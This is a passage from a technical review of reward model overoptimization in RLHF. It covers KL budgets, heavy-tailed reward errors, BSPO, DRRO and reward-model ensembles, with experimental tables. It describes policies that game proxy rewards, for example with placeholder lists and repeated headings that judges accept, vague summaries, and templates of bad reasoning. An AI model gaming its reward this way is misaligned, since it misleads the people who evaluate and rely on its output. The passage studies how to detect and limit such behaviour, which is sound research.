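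*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tests initial shift under GRPO more simply. The researchers trained one reward model on pairs of responses from the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They trained the policy against each reward model and measured its win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, and its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria.

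| Reward model's training responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The reward model trained on Gemini's responses produced a worse policy by both measures. Adding those responses to the policy's own raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. The researchers suspect that the extra responses taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge scores highly. Gemini's responses were also better than the policy's, so the test can't separate the effect of unfamiliar style from the effect of comparing only good answers. It does show that high-quality training responses don't compensate for a lack of on-policy ones.

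### Rubric rewards on unfamiliar tasks

None of these experiments yields a numerical gold curve over a long run. *Rubric Dropout* does, but its reward comes from GPT-4o-mini checking each response against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for the prompt, rather than from a reward model trained on preference pairs. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini marks as satisfied.

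The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on the hard subset of HealthBench, which has 1,000 different prompts with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's responses to give the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded them to give the gold score.

Gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell while proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. Between steps 400 and 600, gold score averaged 28.2%, while the reward on the training prompts averaged 98.0%.

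The distribution shift here is in the evaluation tasks. During training, the judge scored answers to the training prompts against those prompts' own rubrics. The researchers did not measure gold scores on the training prompts, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline would have occurred on familiar tasks. It shows that overoptimization can damage performance on unfamiliar tasks, but not that unfamiliar tasks caused the overoptimization.

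Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false acceptances. At step 600, it accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and rejected only 2.5% when the gold judge accepted them. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. In a parallel run on science questions, every late response reached the length limit, and the policy's gold score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

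A constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down, but it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The gold judge's errors might still change with the policy's style. Almost every configuration also had only one run.

The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Each step uses the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt, which keeps their rewards comparable. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, by 2.0 points on medical tasks and 7.0 on science tasks.

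The peak on medical tasks hardly changed (31.5% compared with 31.2%), so the benefit came mainly from a slower decline. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. The benefit also varied with model size, and dropping half of the criteria made no difference on medical tasks for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

### How far a shift could move the peak

Under the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, a shift could move the reinforcement learning peak much more than the best-of-n peak. Gold reward peaks at a distance from the reference policy of d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a shift lowers α/β by 20%, either because gold reward rises less steeply at first or because the curve bends down more strongly, the best-of-n peak moves 20% closer to the reference policy. The reinforcement learning distance is multiplied by exp(−0.2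 · α/β), where α/β is the original ratio. If that ratio was 3, the peak moves 45% closer.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α/β before and after the shift | 4 and 3.2 | 3 and 2.4 |
| d at the peak | 2.0 and 1.6 | 7.4 and 4.1 |
| KL divergence at the peak, in nats | 4.0 and 2.6 | 55 and 16 |
| Change in d at the peak | 20% closer | 45% closer |
| Loss from stopping at the old peak instead of the new one | 6% | 27% |

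For best-of-n, the best n falls from about 147 to 34, but a developer who kept using 147 would lose only 6% of the gold reward available at the new peak. A developer who kept the old KL budget for reinforcement learning would lose 27%. The reinforcement learning peak would move 33% closer to the initial policy if α/β started at 2, and 55% closer if it started at 4.

A 20% fall isn't extreme. By the same rough calculation, the difference in accuracy between the first and last of the five reward models that Razin and colleagues trained would imply a 44% fall in α if the bend stayed the same.

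But this is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues fitted both formulas to reward models that started on-distribution, and nobody refitted them after a shift in any of the experiments in this section. The starting ratios in the table are invented, and a real shift might not lower α/β by the same percentage for both methods. For reinforcement learning, the ratio also depends on errors that appear only as the policy drifts.

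## What a KL budget controls and what it misses

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but the reward model's errors depend on how far the responses are from its training data. The policy may already be far from that data at the start of training, when the KL divergence is zero, and moving towards the data uses up the budget just as moving away does.

### A bound on the added error

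Let the error e(x, y) be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and suppose it always lies between −M and M. A KL budget then limits how much the average error can change:

1. For one prompt, the change in average error is the sum of (π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x)) · e(x, y) over all responses. No error is larger than M, so the change is at most M times the sum of the absolute differences in probability.
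2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that sum is at most √(2·KL).
3. The square root curves downward, so the average of this limit over many prompts is no higher than its value at the average KL divergence.

Together, these steps give

|average error under π − average error under π_ref| ≤ M√(2·KL).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1, and the KL budget is 0.02 nats. The average error can then change by at most 0.2. If it starts at 0, it ends between −0.2 and 0.2. If an initial shift makes the reward model overrate the reference policy's responses by 0.3 on average, the error ends between 0.1 and 0.5, and a budget of zero would leave it at 0.3.

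A starting error makes the policy look better than it is, but only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt misdirect optimization. The gain in gold reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the change in average error. If proxy reward rose by 0.25 in the example, gold reward rose by at least 0.05, regardless of the starting error. The bound doesn't depend on how common the misdirecting errors are, because M describes only the largest possible error.

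Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a bound that does take this into account. For any λ > 0, the average absolute error under the policy is at most

(KL + log E_ref[e^(λ|e|)]) / λ,

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. A budget limits the first term. The second depends only on how badly the reward model scores the reference policy's responses, so it stays the same during training but differs between reward models.

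For example, suppose the reward model's score for each response is either correct or off by 1. With the best choice of λ, the bound gives the largest share of wrongly scored responses that a policy can produce within a given KL budget.

| Misjudged share under the reference policy | Largest share at 0.5 nats | Largest share at 1 nat | KL at which every response can be misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
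| 0.1% | 13% | 22% | 6.9 nats |
| 1% | 22% | 36% | 4.6 nats |
| 10% | 50% | 69% | 2.3 nats |

These are worst cases, but they show how little a budget guarantees. The simpler bound is already useless at 2 nats, where it allows a change of 2M, the largest possible. Policies trained by reinforcement learning often move tens of nats. A budget of that size doesn't rule out the worst direction, so if it helps, it is because training didn't go that way.

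### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors have no upper limit, M is infinite and the first bound does not limit the added error. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL budget does not limit the average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the budget.

The construction raises the total probability of responses with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, so these responses add at least about c to the average reward. As t increases, the policy produces them less often, which lowers the KL divergence, but they also become rarer under the reference policy, which raises it. With a heavy tail, the first effect is stronger, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

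Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average error by 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above one million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a budget of 0.15 nats would limit the increase to 0.55.

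The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing under a KL penalty. They also searched for extreme scores with an adversarial attack, which changes a response token by token to raise its reward. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, and its KL divergence from the reference policy would be 13 nats because the sequence is so improbable. This fits their other evidence that current reward models are light-tailed.

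Clipping the proxy reward to a fixed range prevents the failure as long as the gold reward is also bounded, but it can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results either, because the proof that optimization keeps improving true quality also assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the two were not independent. They conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why RLHF works.

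A later reply replaces KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α = log E_ref[(π/π_ref)^α] / (α − 1), with α > 1,

which approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats for the threshold of 1,000 and 18.4 nats for the threshold of one million. It therefore grows as the KL divergence shrinks, and a limit on it would stop the policy from exploiting ever rarer errors.

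Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks on the reward, higher-order Rényi penalties suppressed extreme rewards better than a KL penalty and kept proxy and gold reward in closer agreement. But like KL divergence, Rényi divergence is measured from the reference policy, so it misses an initial shift. It is also never smaller than KL divergence, so a budget of the same number of nats excludes more policies, including some good ones.

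### KL penalties in experiments

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several penalty coefficients. At a given KL divergence, gold reward was the same for every coefficient, but proxy reward was higher with the penalty than without it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have.

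The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also has an implicit penalty on moving away from the *previous* policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why. Their proxy also started on-distribution, so the experiment does not show how a penalty behaves after an initial shift.

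*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports more favourable results for the KL penalty. Training without any regularization usually improved only modestly on the initial policy, while a KL penalty of well-chosen strength worked "decently well". These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, because a penalty that acts like early stopping will improve any run that would otherwise overoptimize, even if it doesn't raise the gold reward available at a given divergence.

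In most of the same paper's tests, gradient regularization, which discourages large gradients during training, worked better than a KL penalty. It performed best overall without any KL term, and its advantage over the KL penalty was greatest with weaker reward models. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with a periodically reset reference policy did slightly better than gradient regularization. Each reset changes the policy from which KL is measured, so the KL budget is no longer fixed.

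Wang and colleagues call KL control a last-resort hedge. It shrinks the set of policies that training can reach, but within that set the policy still maximizes the same flawed reward. The experiments are consistent with this description. A well-chosen penalty can keep a policy from passing its peak, but there is little evidence that it raises the peak.

### Why a budget does not transfer

A KL budget that works for best-of-n sampling can be riskier in reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 is about 3.2 nats from the reference policy and makes no response more than 64 times as likely. Within the same 3.2 nats, reinforcement learning could make one answer about 150 trillion times as likely, so that the policy gives it 10% of the time. Best-of-64 would almost never draw that answer.

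Reinforcement learning usually uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before gold reward peaks. A developer who applied a best-of-n budget to PPO would probably stop too early, and one who applied a PPO budget to best-of-n would probably optimize past the peak.

Budgets don't transfer reliably between reinforcement learning algorithms either. When Wang and colleagues trained the same policy against the same proxy without a KL penalty, gold reward peaked at 27 nats under PPO and 39 nats under GRPO. The right budget also depends on response length, because a response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Their responses had at most 128 tokens, so 27 nats was at least 0.21 nats per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token response would diverge by more than 200 nats, while a budget of 27 nats would allow only 0.027 nats per token.

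Changing the reward model can invalidate a KL budget even when the policy, algorithm and response length stay the same. In the table of misjudged responses, raising the share of errors under the reference policy from 1% to 10% nearly doubles the worst case at 1 nat. In the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores, using the old budget after an initial shift left the policy worse than no optimization. Neither KL divergence nor average proxy reward reveals such a change, so a developer has to measure gold reward again before reusing a budget.

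### Penalizing text outside the reward model's data

A more direct approach is to measure distance from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this token by token with an algorithm called behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO):

1. Train the reward model to do two jobs, scoring responses and predicting the next token of the responses in its training data.
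2. During PPO, look up the predicted probability of each token that the policy writes. A token counts as *supported* if this probability is above 0.0001.
3. When the policy writes an unsupported token, set the training target of PPO's value network, which predicts the expected reward, to −15 from that point. This is lower than any real reward.
4. Update the policy as usual. Choices that lead to unsupported tokens now look bad, so the policy makes them less often.

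Once the policy writes only supported tokens, the penalty no longer affects those tokens' estimated values. A KL penalty, by contrast, also applies to harmless changes. In an idealized version of the algorithm, Dai and colleagues prove that every update improves the policy, as measured by the proxy reward, until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. Because the proof relies on the proxy reward, it does not exclude overoptimization within the supported region.

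To check whether unsupported tokens indicate reward errors, the researchers paired responses from ordinary PPO runs with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. In three runs, the proxy ranked 72% to 76% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported, but only 58% to 62% when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from PPO selecting responses that the proxy overrates rather than from unfamiliar text.

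The main experiments used Alpaca-7B as the policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. Gold reward kept rising under BSPO with all three proxies and ended higher than under any other method tested, while most of the others overoptimized. Policies trained with BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where those trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse.

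In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as the judge. It preferred the BSPO policy to the initial policy in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158. For PPO without a penalty, the figures were 50.8% and 46.8%.

The threshold needs careful tuning, since Dai and colleagues found slower improvement at 0.001 and at 0.0000001 than at values in between. Because the test judges one token at a time, it can also miss answers that are unusual only as a whole. In the earlier example, 1% of the reference policy's paragraphs end with a reassuring remark. If the reward model was trained on that policy's answers, each remark would probably consist of supported tokens. An answer with a remark in all ten paragraphs could then pass the test, although the training data would almost never contain such an answer.

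Unfamiliar prompts are a harder problem. Dai and colleagues point out that a prompt outside the reward model's data may have no supported response, and they leave this case to future work. The predicted token probabilities would also be unreliable on such a prompt.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead applies its constraint in the reward model's internal representation of the responses. This is also meant to prevent reward hacking while leaving the policy more freedom than a token-level KL penalty does.

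### Hedging against a wrong reward

Wang and colleagues change the reward that the policy optimizes and do not restrict how far the policy moves. Their method, distributionally robust regret optimization (DRRO), considers every reward function within a set Wasserstein distance of the proxy. This distance measures how far one distribution must move to become another. For a single prompt, the limit means the absolute changes to the responses' average rewards can add up to at most δ.

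Standard robust optimization (DRO) chooses the policy with the highest reward in the worst case. DRRO instead minimizes the worst-case *regret*, which is how much reward the policy loses compared with the best policy for the same altered reward function. With proxy rewards r_i and policy probabilities π_i, the worst-case regret is

δ + max_i(r_i − δπ_i) − Σ π_i r_i.

The solution gives each response other than the top-scored one a probability of (r_i − t)/δ if its proxy reward r_i exceeds a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top-scored response gets the remaining probability. A larger δ lowers the threshold and spreads probability over more responses.

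In the five-response example, proxy A's three highest-scored responses have proxy rewards of 1.00, 0.92 and 0.80, but gold rewards of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90. Maximizing the proxy therefore gives a gold reward of 0.10. With δ = 1, DRRO gives the three responses probabilities of 43%, 35% and 23%, for an average gold reward of 0.39. DRO gives each a probability of one third, for a higher average of 0.47. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO does at least as well as DRO when the proxy ranks every response correctly, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because proxy A ranks these three in reverse order.

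A language model has too many possible responses for an exact solution, so the practical algorithm adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. Within each group of sampled responses, the bonus is largest for those with a high proxy reward and a low probability. There is no KL penalty, but δ grows in proportion to the KL divergence, so the algorithm hedges more as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Unlike BSPO, it does not penalize unfamiliar text, and a rare response that the proxy overrates can even receive a large bonus.

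The DRRO test used a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with 300 updates and five random seeds. The proxy agreed with a larger gold model on 85.7% of pairs. Rewards are reported as gains over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
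| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

DRRO's peak was 13% higher than GRPO's at a smaller KL divergence. BSPO again let the policy move farther before its peak, but the peak was lower than PPO's, contrary to the results of Dai and colleagues. The two studies used different policies, proxies and implementations, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

No method in this comparison used a KL penalty, so the test doesn't show that DRRO beats a well-tuned penalty. If a penalty only acts like early stopping, PPO or GRPO would reach about the same peak with it as without it. Wang and colleagues also chose DRRO's settings using the gold model, which may have favoured DRRO.

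The main test probably involved little initial distribution shift, because the researchers had fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 pairs of the policy's responses labelled by the gold model. Without that fine-tuning, the proxy agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, and the researchers report stronger overoptimization and larger differences between methods. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more similarly.

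## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Its *members* may differ in random seed, training data or starting model. Combining their scores can reduce errors that only some members make, and disagreement between members may indicate which scores are unreliable. Both benefits require the members to make different errors. Unlike a KL budget, which limits how far the policy moves, an ensemble changes the reward of particular responses.

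### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the members' scores:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score, which prevents overrating as long as one member doesn't overrate the response.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose an ensemble of five members scores three responses to a prompt. Each list gives the members' scores in the same order.

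| Response | Members' scores | Gold reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Disputed | 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Far-off | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −1.0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The ensemble's fifth member greatly overrates the disputed response. Ranking by the mean score puts that response above the familiar one, but ranking by the minimum or the variance-penalized score does not. All three rules rank the far-off response highest, although it is the worst. Its scores have the same variance as the familiar response's, so changing the penalty weight λ would not reverse the order of these two.

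The members' scores also need a common zero point, which training on pairs doesn't provide. If one member scored everything 10 points lower than the others, its score would always be the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like that single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses the same penalty and warns that developers often overlook the problem.

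### Ensembles trained on the policy's own responses

Coste and colleagues combined five proxies that started on-distribution and differed only in their random seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score.

In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models achieved about 30% more gold reward than single proxies on average. When the researchers mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, the advantage grew to about 75%. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum reward, or by its mean reward with a variance penalty, led to no overoptimization in either case. Scoring by the mean alone led to overoptimization when some labels were wrong.

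Under PPO without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward and penalizing its variance each reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it over 3,000 steps, with no notable loss of gold reward. With the mislabelled data, a single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold reward the policy could reach.

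The penalty seems to have worked by limiting how far PPO moved towards responses on which the ensemble members disagreed. With mislabelled data, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the mean minus 0.1 times the variance.

Ensembles also helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Four-member ensembles did noticeably better than three-member ones, but adding a fifth member helped little.

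These conditions favour an ensemble. Random mislabelling isn't tied to any particular kind of response, so it doesn't give the members a shared bias. The policy also generated the training responses, so the experiments don't show how an ensemble performs when the policy's responses already differ from the training data at the start of optimization.

### Ensembles trained on other models' responses

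Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences between responses that their policies had not written, so the reward models were already off-distribution when policy optimization began. In the dialogue task, for example, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses in the preference data, and the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and size. The three tasks were dialogue, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles in a way that was consistent with the source.

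The 25 models had similar accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores differed more on responses that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its score was on average 2.21 higher than for a single sample. Other models with the same pretraining gave the selected summaries 89% of that gain, and models with different pretraining gave them 76%. Two models with the same pretraining selected the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining.

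Disagreement between the reward models also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. These comparisons reveal only errors that differ between models, so they would show no error if all 25 overrated a summary equally.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* share their pretraining, while each member of a *pretraining ensemble* is pretrained separately. The researchers used a larger T5 reward model, with 11 billion parameters, to compare the Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-64 with the reference policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won 90% of the time for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for single models on average. On dialogue with best-of-32, the corresponding figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

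All of these figures use the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The more conservative rules were slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

Under PPO, the benefit depended on the reward models' size and the strength of the KL penalty. The table shows the larger model's average reward for Reddit summaries, and the ensembles again use the mean.

| KL penalty coefficient | 220M: single | 220M: fine-tuning ensemble | 220M: pretraining ensemble | 3B: single | 3B: fine-tuning ensemble | 3B: pretraining ensemble |
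|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the 220-million-parameter models, lowering the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 made the policy worse in every case, by 1.33 for single models, 0.85 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 0.47 for the pretraining ensemble. The 3-billion-parameter models showed no such decline, but the judge was trained on the same preference data and may have shared those models' errors. Evaluation with a version of PaLM 2 that was not trained on those data showed more overoptimization, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew.

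### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles didn't prevent several changes in the policies' writing. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. Policies trained against single ensemble members changed in similar ways.

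A more varied group of evaluators can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a policy on grade-school math problems, with several language models evaluating its solutions. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned templates for bad reasoning that most evaluators accepted. No matched run used evaluators trained on the policy's own solutions, so the effect of the initial distribution shift is unknown.

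### Why the two main studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models but could still be overoptimized when the KL penalty was absent or weak. Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules with a small KL penalty solve the problem, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduce it. The studies differed in training length, labels and the source of the training responses.

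Training length is probably the least important difference between the two studies. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, while Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 in their main runs, but the latter's ensembles stayed stable when they extended training to 10,000. However, a step may not involve the same amount of optimization in both studies. Their KL figures can't be used to compare the amounts, because Coste and colleagues averaged half the squared logarithm of the probability ratio, which approximates KL divergence only when the policy has changed little.

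The labels probably matter more. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so every ensemble member could learn to reward length. The experiments by Coste and colleagues counted any bias in the gold model as quality. In one answer they print, a policy trained with the variance penalty places Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. If the gold model misses such mistakes, its reward can keep rising as they accumulate.

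Labels don't explain the lists as easily, because lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The ensemble members must have generalized in similar ways from other features of the data or from pretraining. Training on another model's responses could make this more likely, since those responses may cover the policy's own style poorly. Policy drift could have the same effect even if there was no distribution shift at the start.

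Neither study changed only the source of the training responses. A decisive test would do so by training an ensemble on each of several mixtures of the policy's and other models' responses, as Razin and colleagues did with single reward models.

### Low variance far from the training data

Disagreement between ensemble members isn't a direct measure of distance from the training data. Suppose each additional sentence up to the third improves a summary by 0.5, and further sentences add nothing. Five reward models trained only on summaries of one to three sentences learn to add 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 per sentence, and apply the same rule to longer summaries.

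| Sentences | Gold reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.007 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 10.00 | 9.20 | 0.320 | 9.84 |

The variance is 44 times as large for the long summary, but the penalty is only 0.16, while the error is 8.5. λ would have to be about 27 to rank the two summaries equally. A λ that large would subtract more than 50 points from the disputed response in the earlier example.

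More training data would bring the five slopes closer together and reduce the variance further, but the error at 20 sentences would stay the same. Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failures they observed. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where members may all extrapolate in the same way. They suspect that other common methods, such as random dropout, have the same weakness.

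Disagreement can also increase as responses become more familiar. In DPO, a higher β holds the policy closer to the reference policy. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that policies trained with a higher β wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, but that the ensemble's uncertainty was higher. *Pessimism's Paradox* attributes this to the responses' low diversity. Its measure of distance is crude, because it compares each response's internal representation with the average of a small sample of training examples, and a response can be close to that average without resembling any one example.

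Distance-aware methods try to make uncertainty grow as inputs become less like the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) argues that a model needs this kind of uncertainty as well as uncertainty about ambiguous cases near a decision boundary. It uses a method introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), which replaces a network's output layer with a Gaussian process so that uncertainty depends on how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples. The method also constrains the earlier layers so that different inputs keep different representations.

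A Bayesian linear head takes less compute but is only partly distance-aware. It multiplies a response's representation z by a set of weights and estimates how uncertain each weight is. *RewardUQ* gives the standard deviation of the reward as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H adds up how much the training pairs differ in each direction, plus a small constant. If 10,000 pairs each differ by one unit in some direction and the constant is 1, moving one unit in that direction adds an uncertainty of about 0.01, while moving one unit in a direction where no pairs differed adds 1.

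This method would therefore detect a new feature, but it would not detect the 20-sentence summary if the training pairs cover the length direction well. A Gaussian process with the usual kernel would give higher uncertainty in both cases, as long as the change alters the representation.

Two papers from 2024 apply related ideas to language models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* estimates a normal distribution for each reward and adds an uncertainty penalty intended for unfamiliar prompts and responses. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last layer. It reports less overoptimization on dialogue and Reddit summaries without the extra computing resources an ensemble needs. Public preference data for these two tasks contain other models' responses, so some initial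 distribution shift is likely, but these results don't isolate its effect.

*RewardUQ* compares four methods for estimating uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned models, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. No method was consistently best. The model's size and initialization had more effect than the method, and larger models were more overconfident. *RewardUQ* trains on three public preference datasets and tests on RewardBench, so it measures performance under a shift between fixed sets of response pairs. It doesn't optimize a policy, so it is unclear how reliable the estimates remain when responses are selected for high reward.

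### The error that averaging leaves

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. Suppose J judges make errors with variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If the judges also use the same zero for each prompt, the expected variance between their scores is

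σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². For a given σ², judges that disagree less therefore have a larger average error. With five judges and σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

An initial shift could change both σ² and ρ. If it doubles σ² from 1 to 2 and raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8, the variance of the average error almost triples, from 0.60 to 1.68, while expected disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.32. A developer who relied on disagreement would conclude that the ensemble had become slightly more reliable.

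Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates a response by 1, their scores are the same as if the response were better by 1 and the judges shared no error. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as results from a program that checks answers.

In an experiment with four real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. By their formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between judges, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In another test, five judges selected from 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Ensembles beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but no rule for combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. The policy was so weak that only 41%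 of the problems had any correct answer to select, which made differences between rules hard to detect. The experiments didn't compare judges that matched the policy with judges that didn't.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for KL-penalized reinforcement learning when each reward model in the ensemble comes from an independent run of the same training procedure. As the ensemble grows, the gold reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model. If that average equals the gold reward, the policy's performance approaches what training on the gold reward itself would achieve. Otherwise, the policy learns from whatever bias the runs share.

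The remaining difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of ensemble members. But the guarantee is weak when the KL penalty is small. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the worst-case constant in the bound is about 5 billion. The researchers didn't test ensembles experimentally, with or without an initial shift.

### Deriving the penalty from a distribution of rewards

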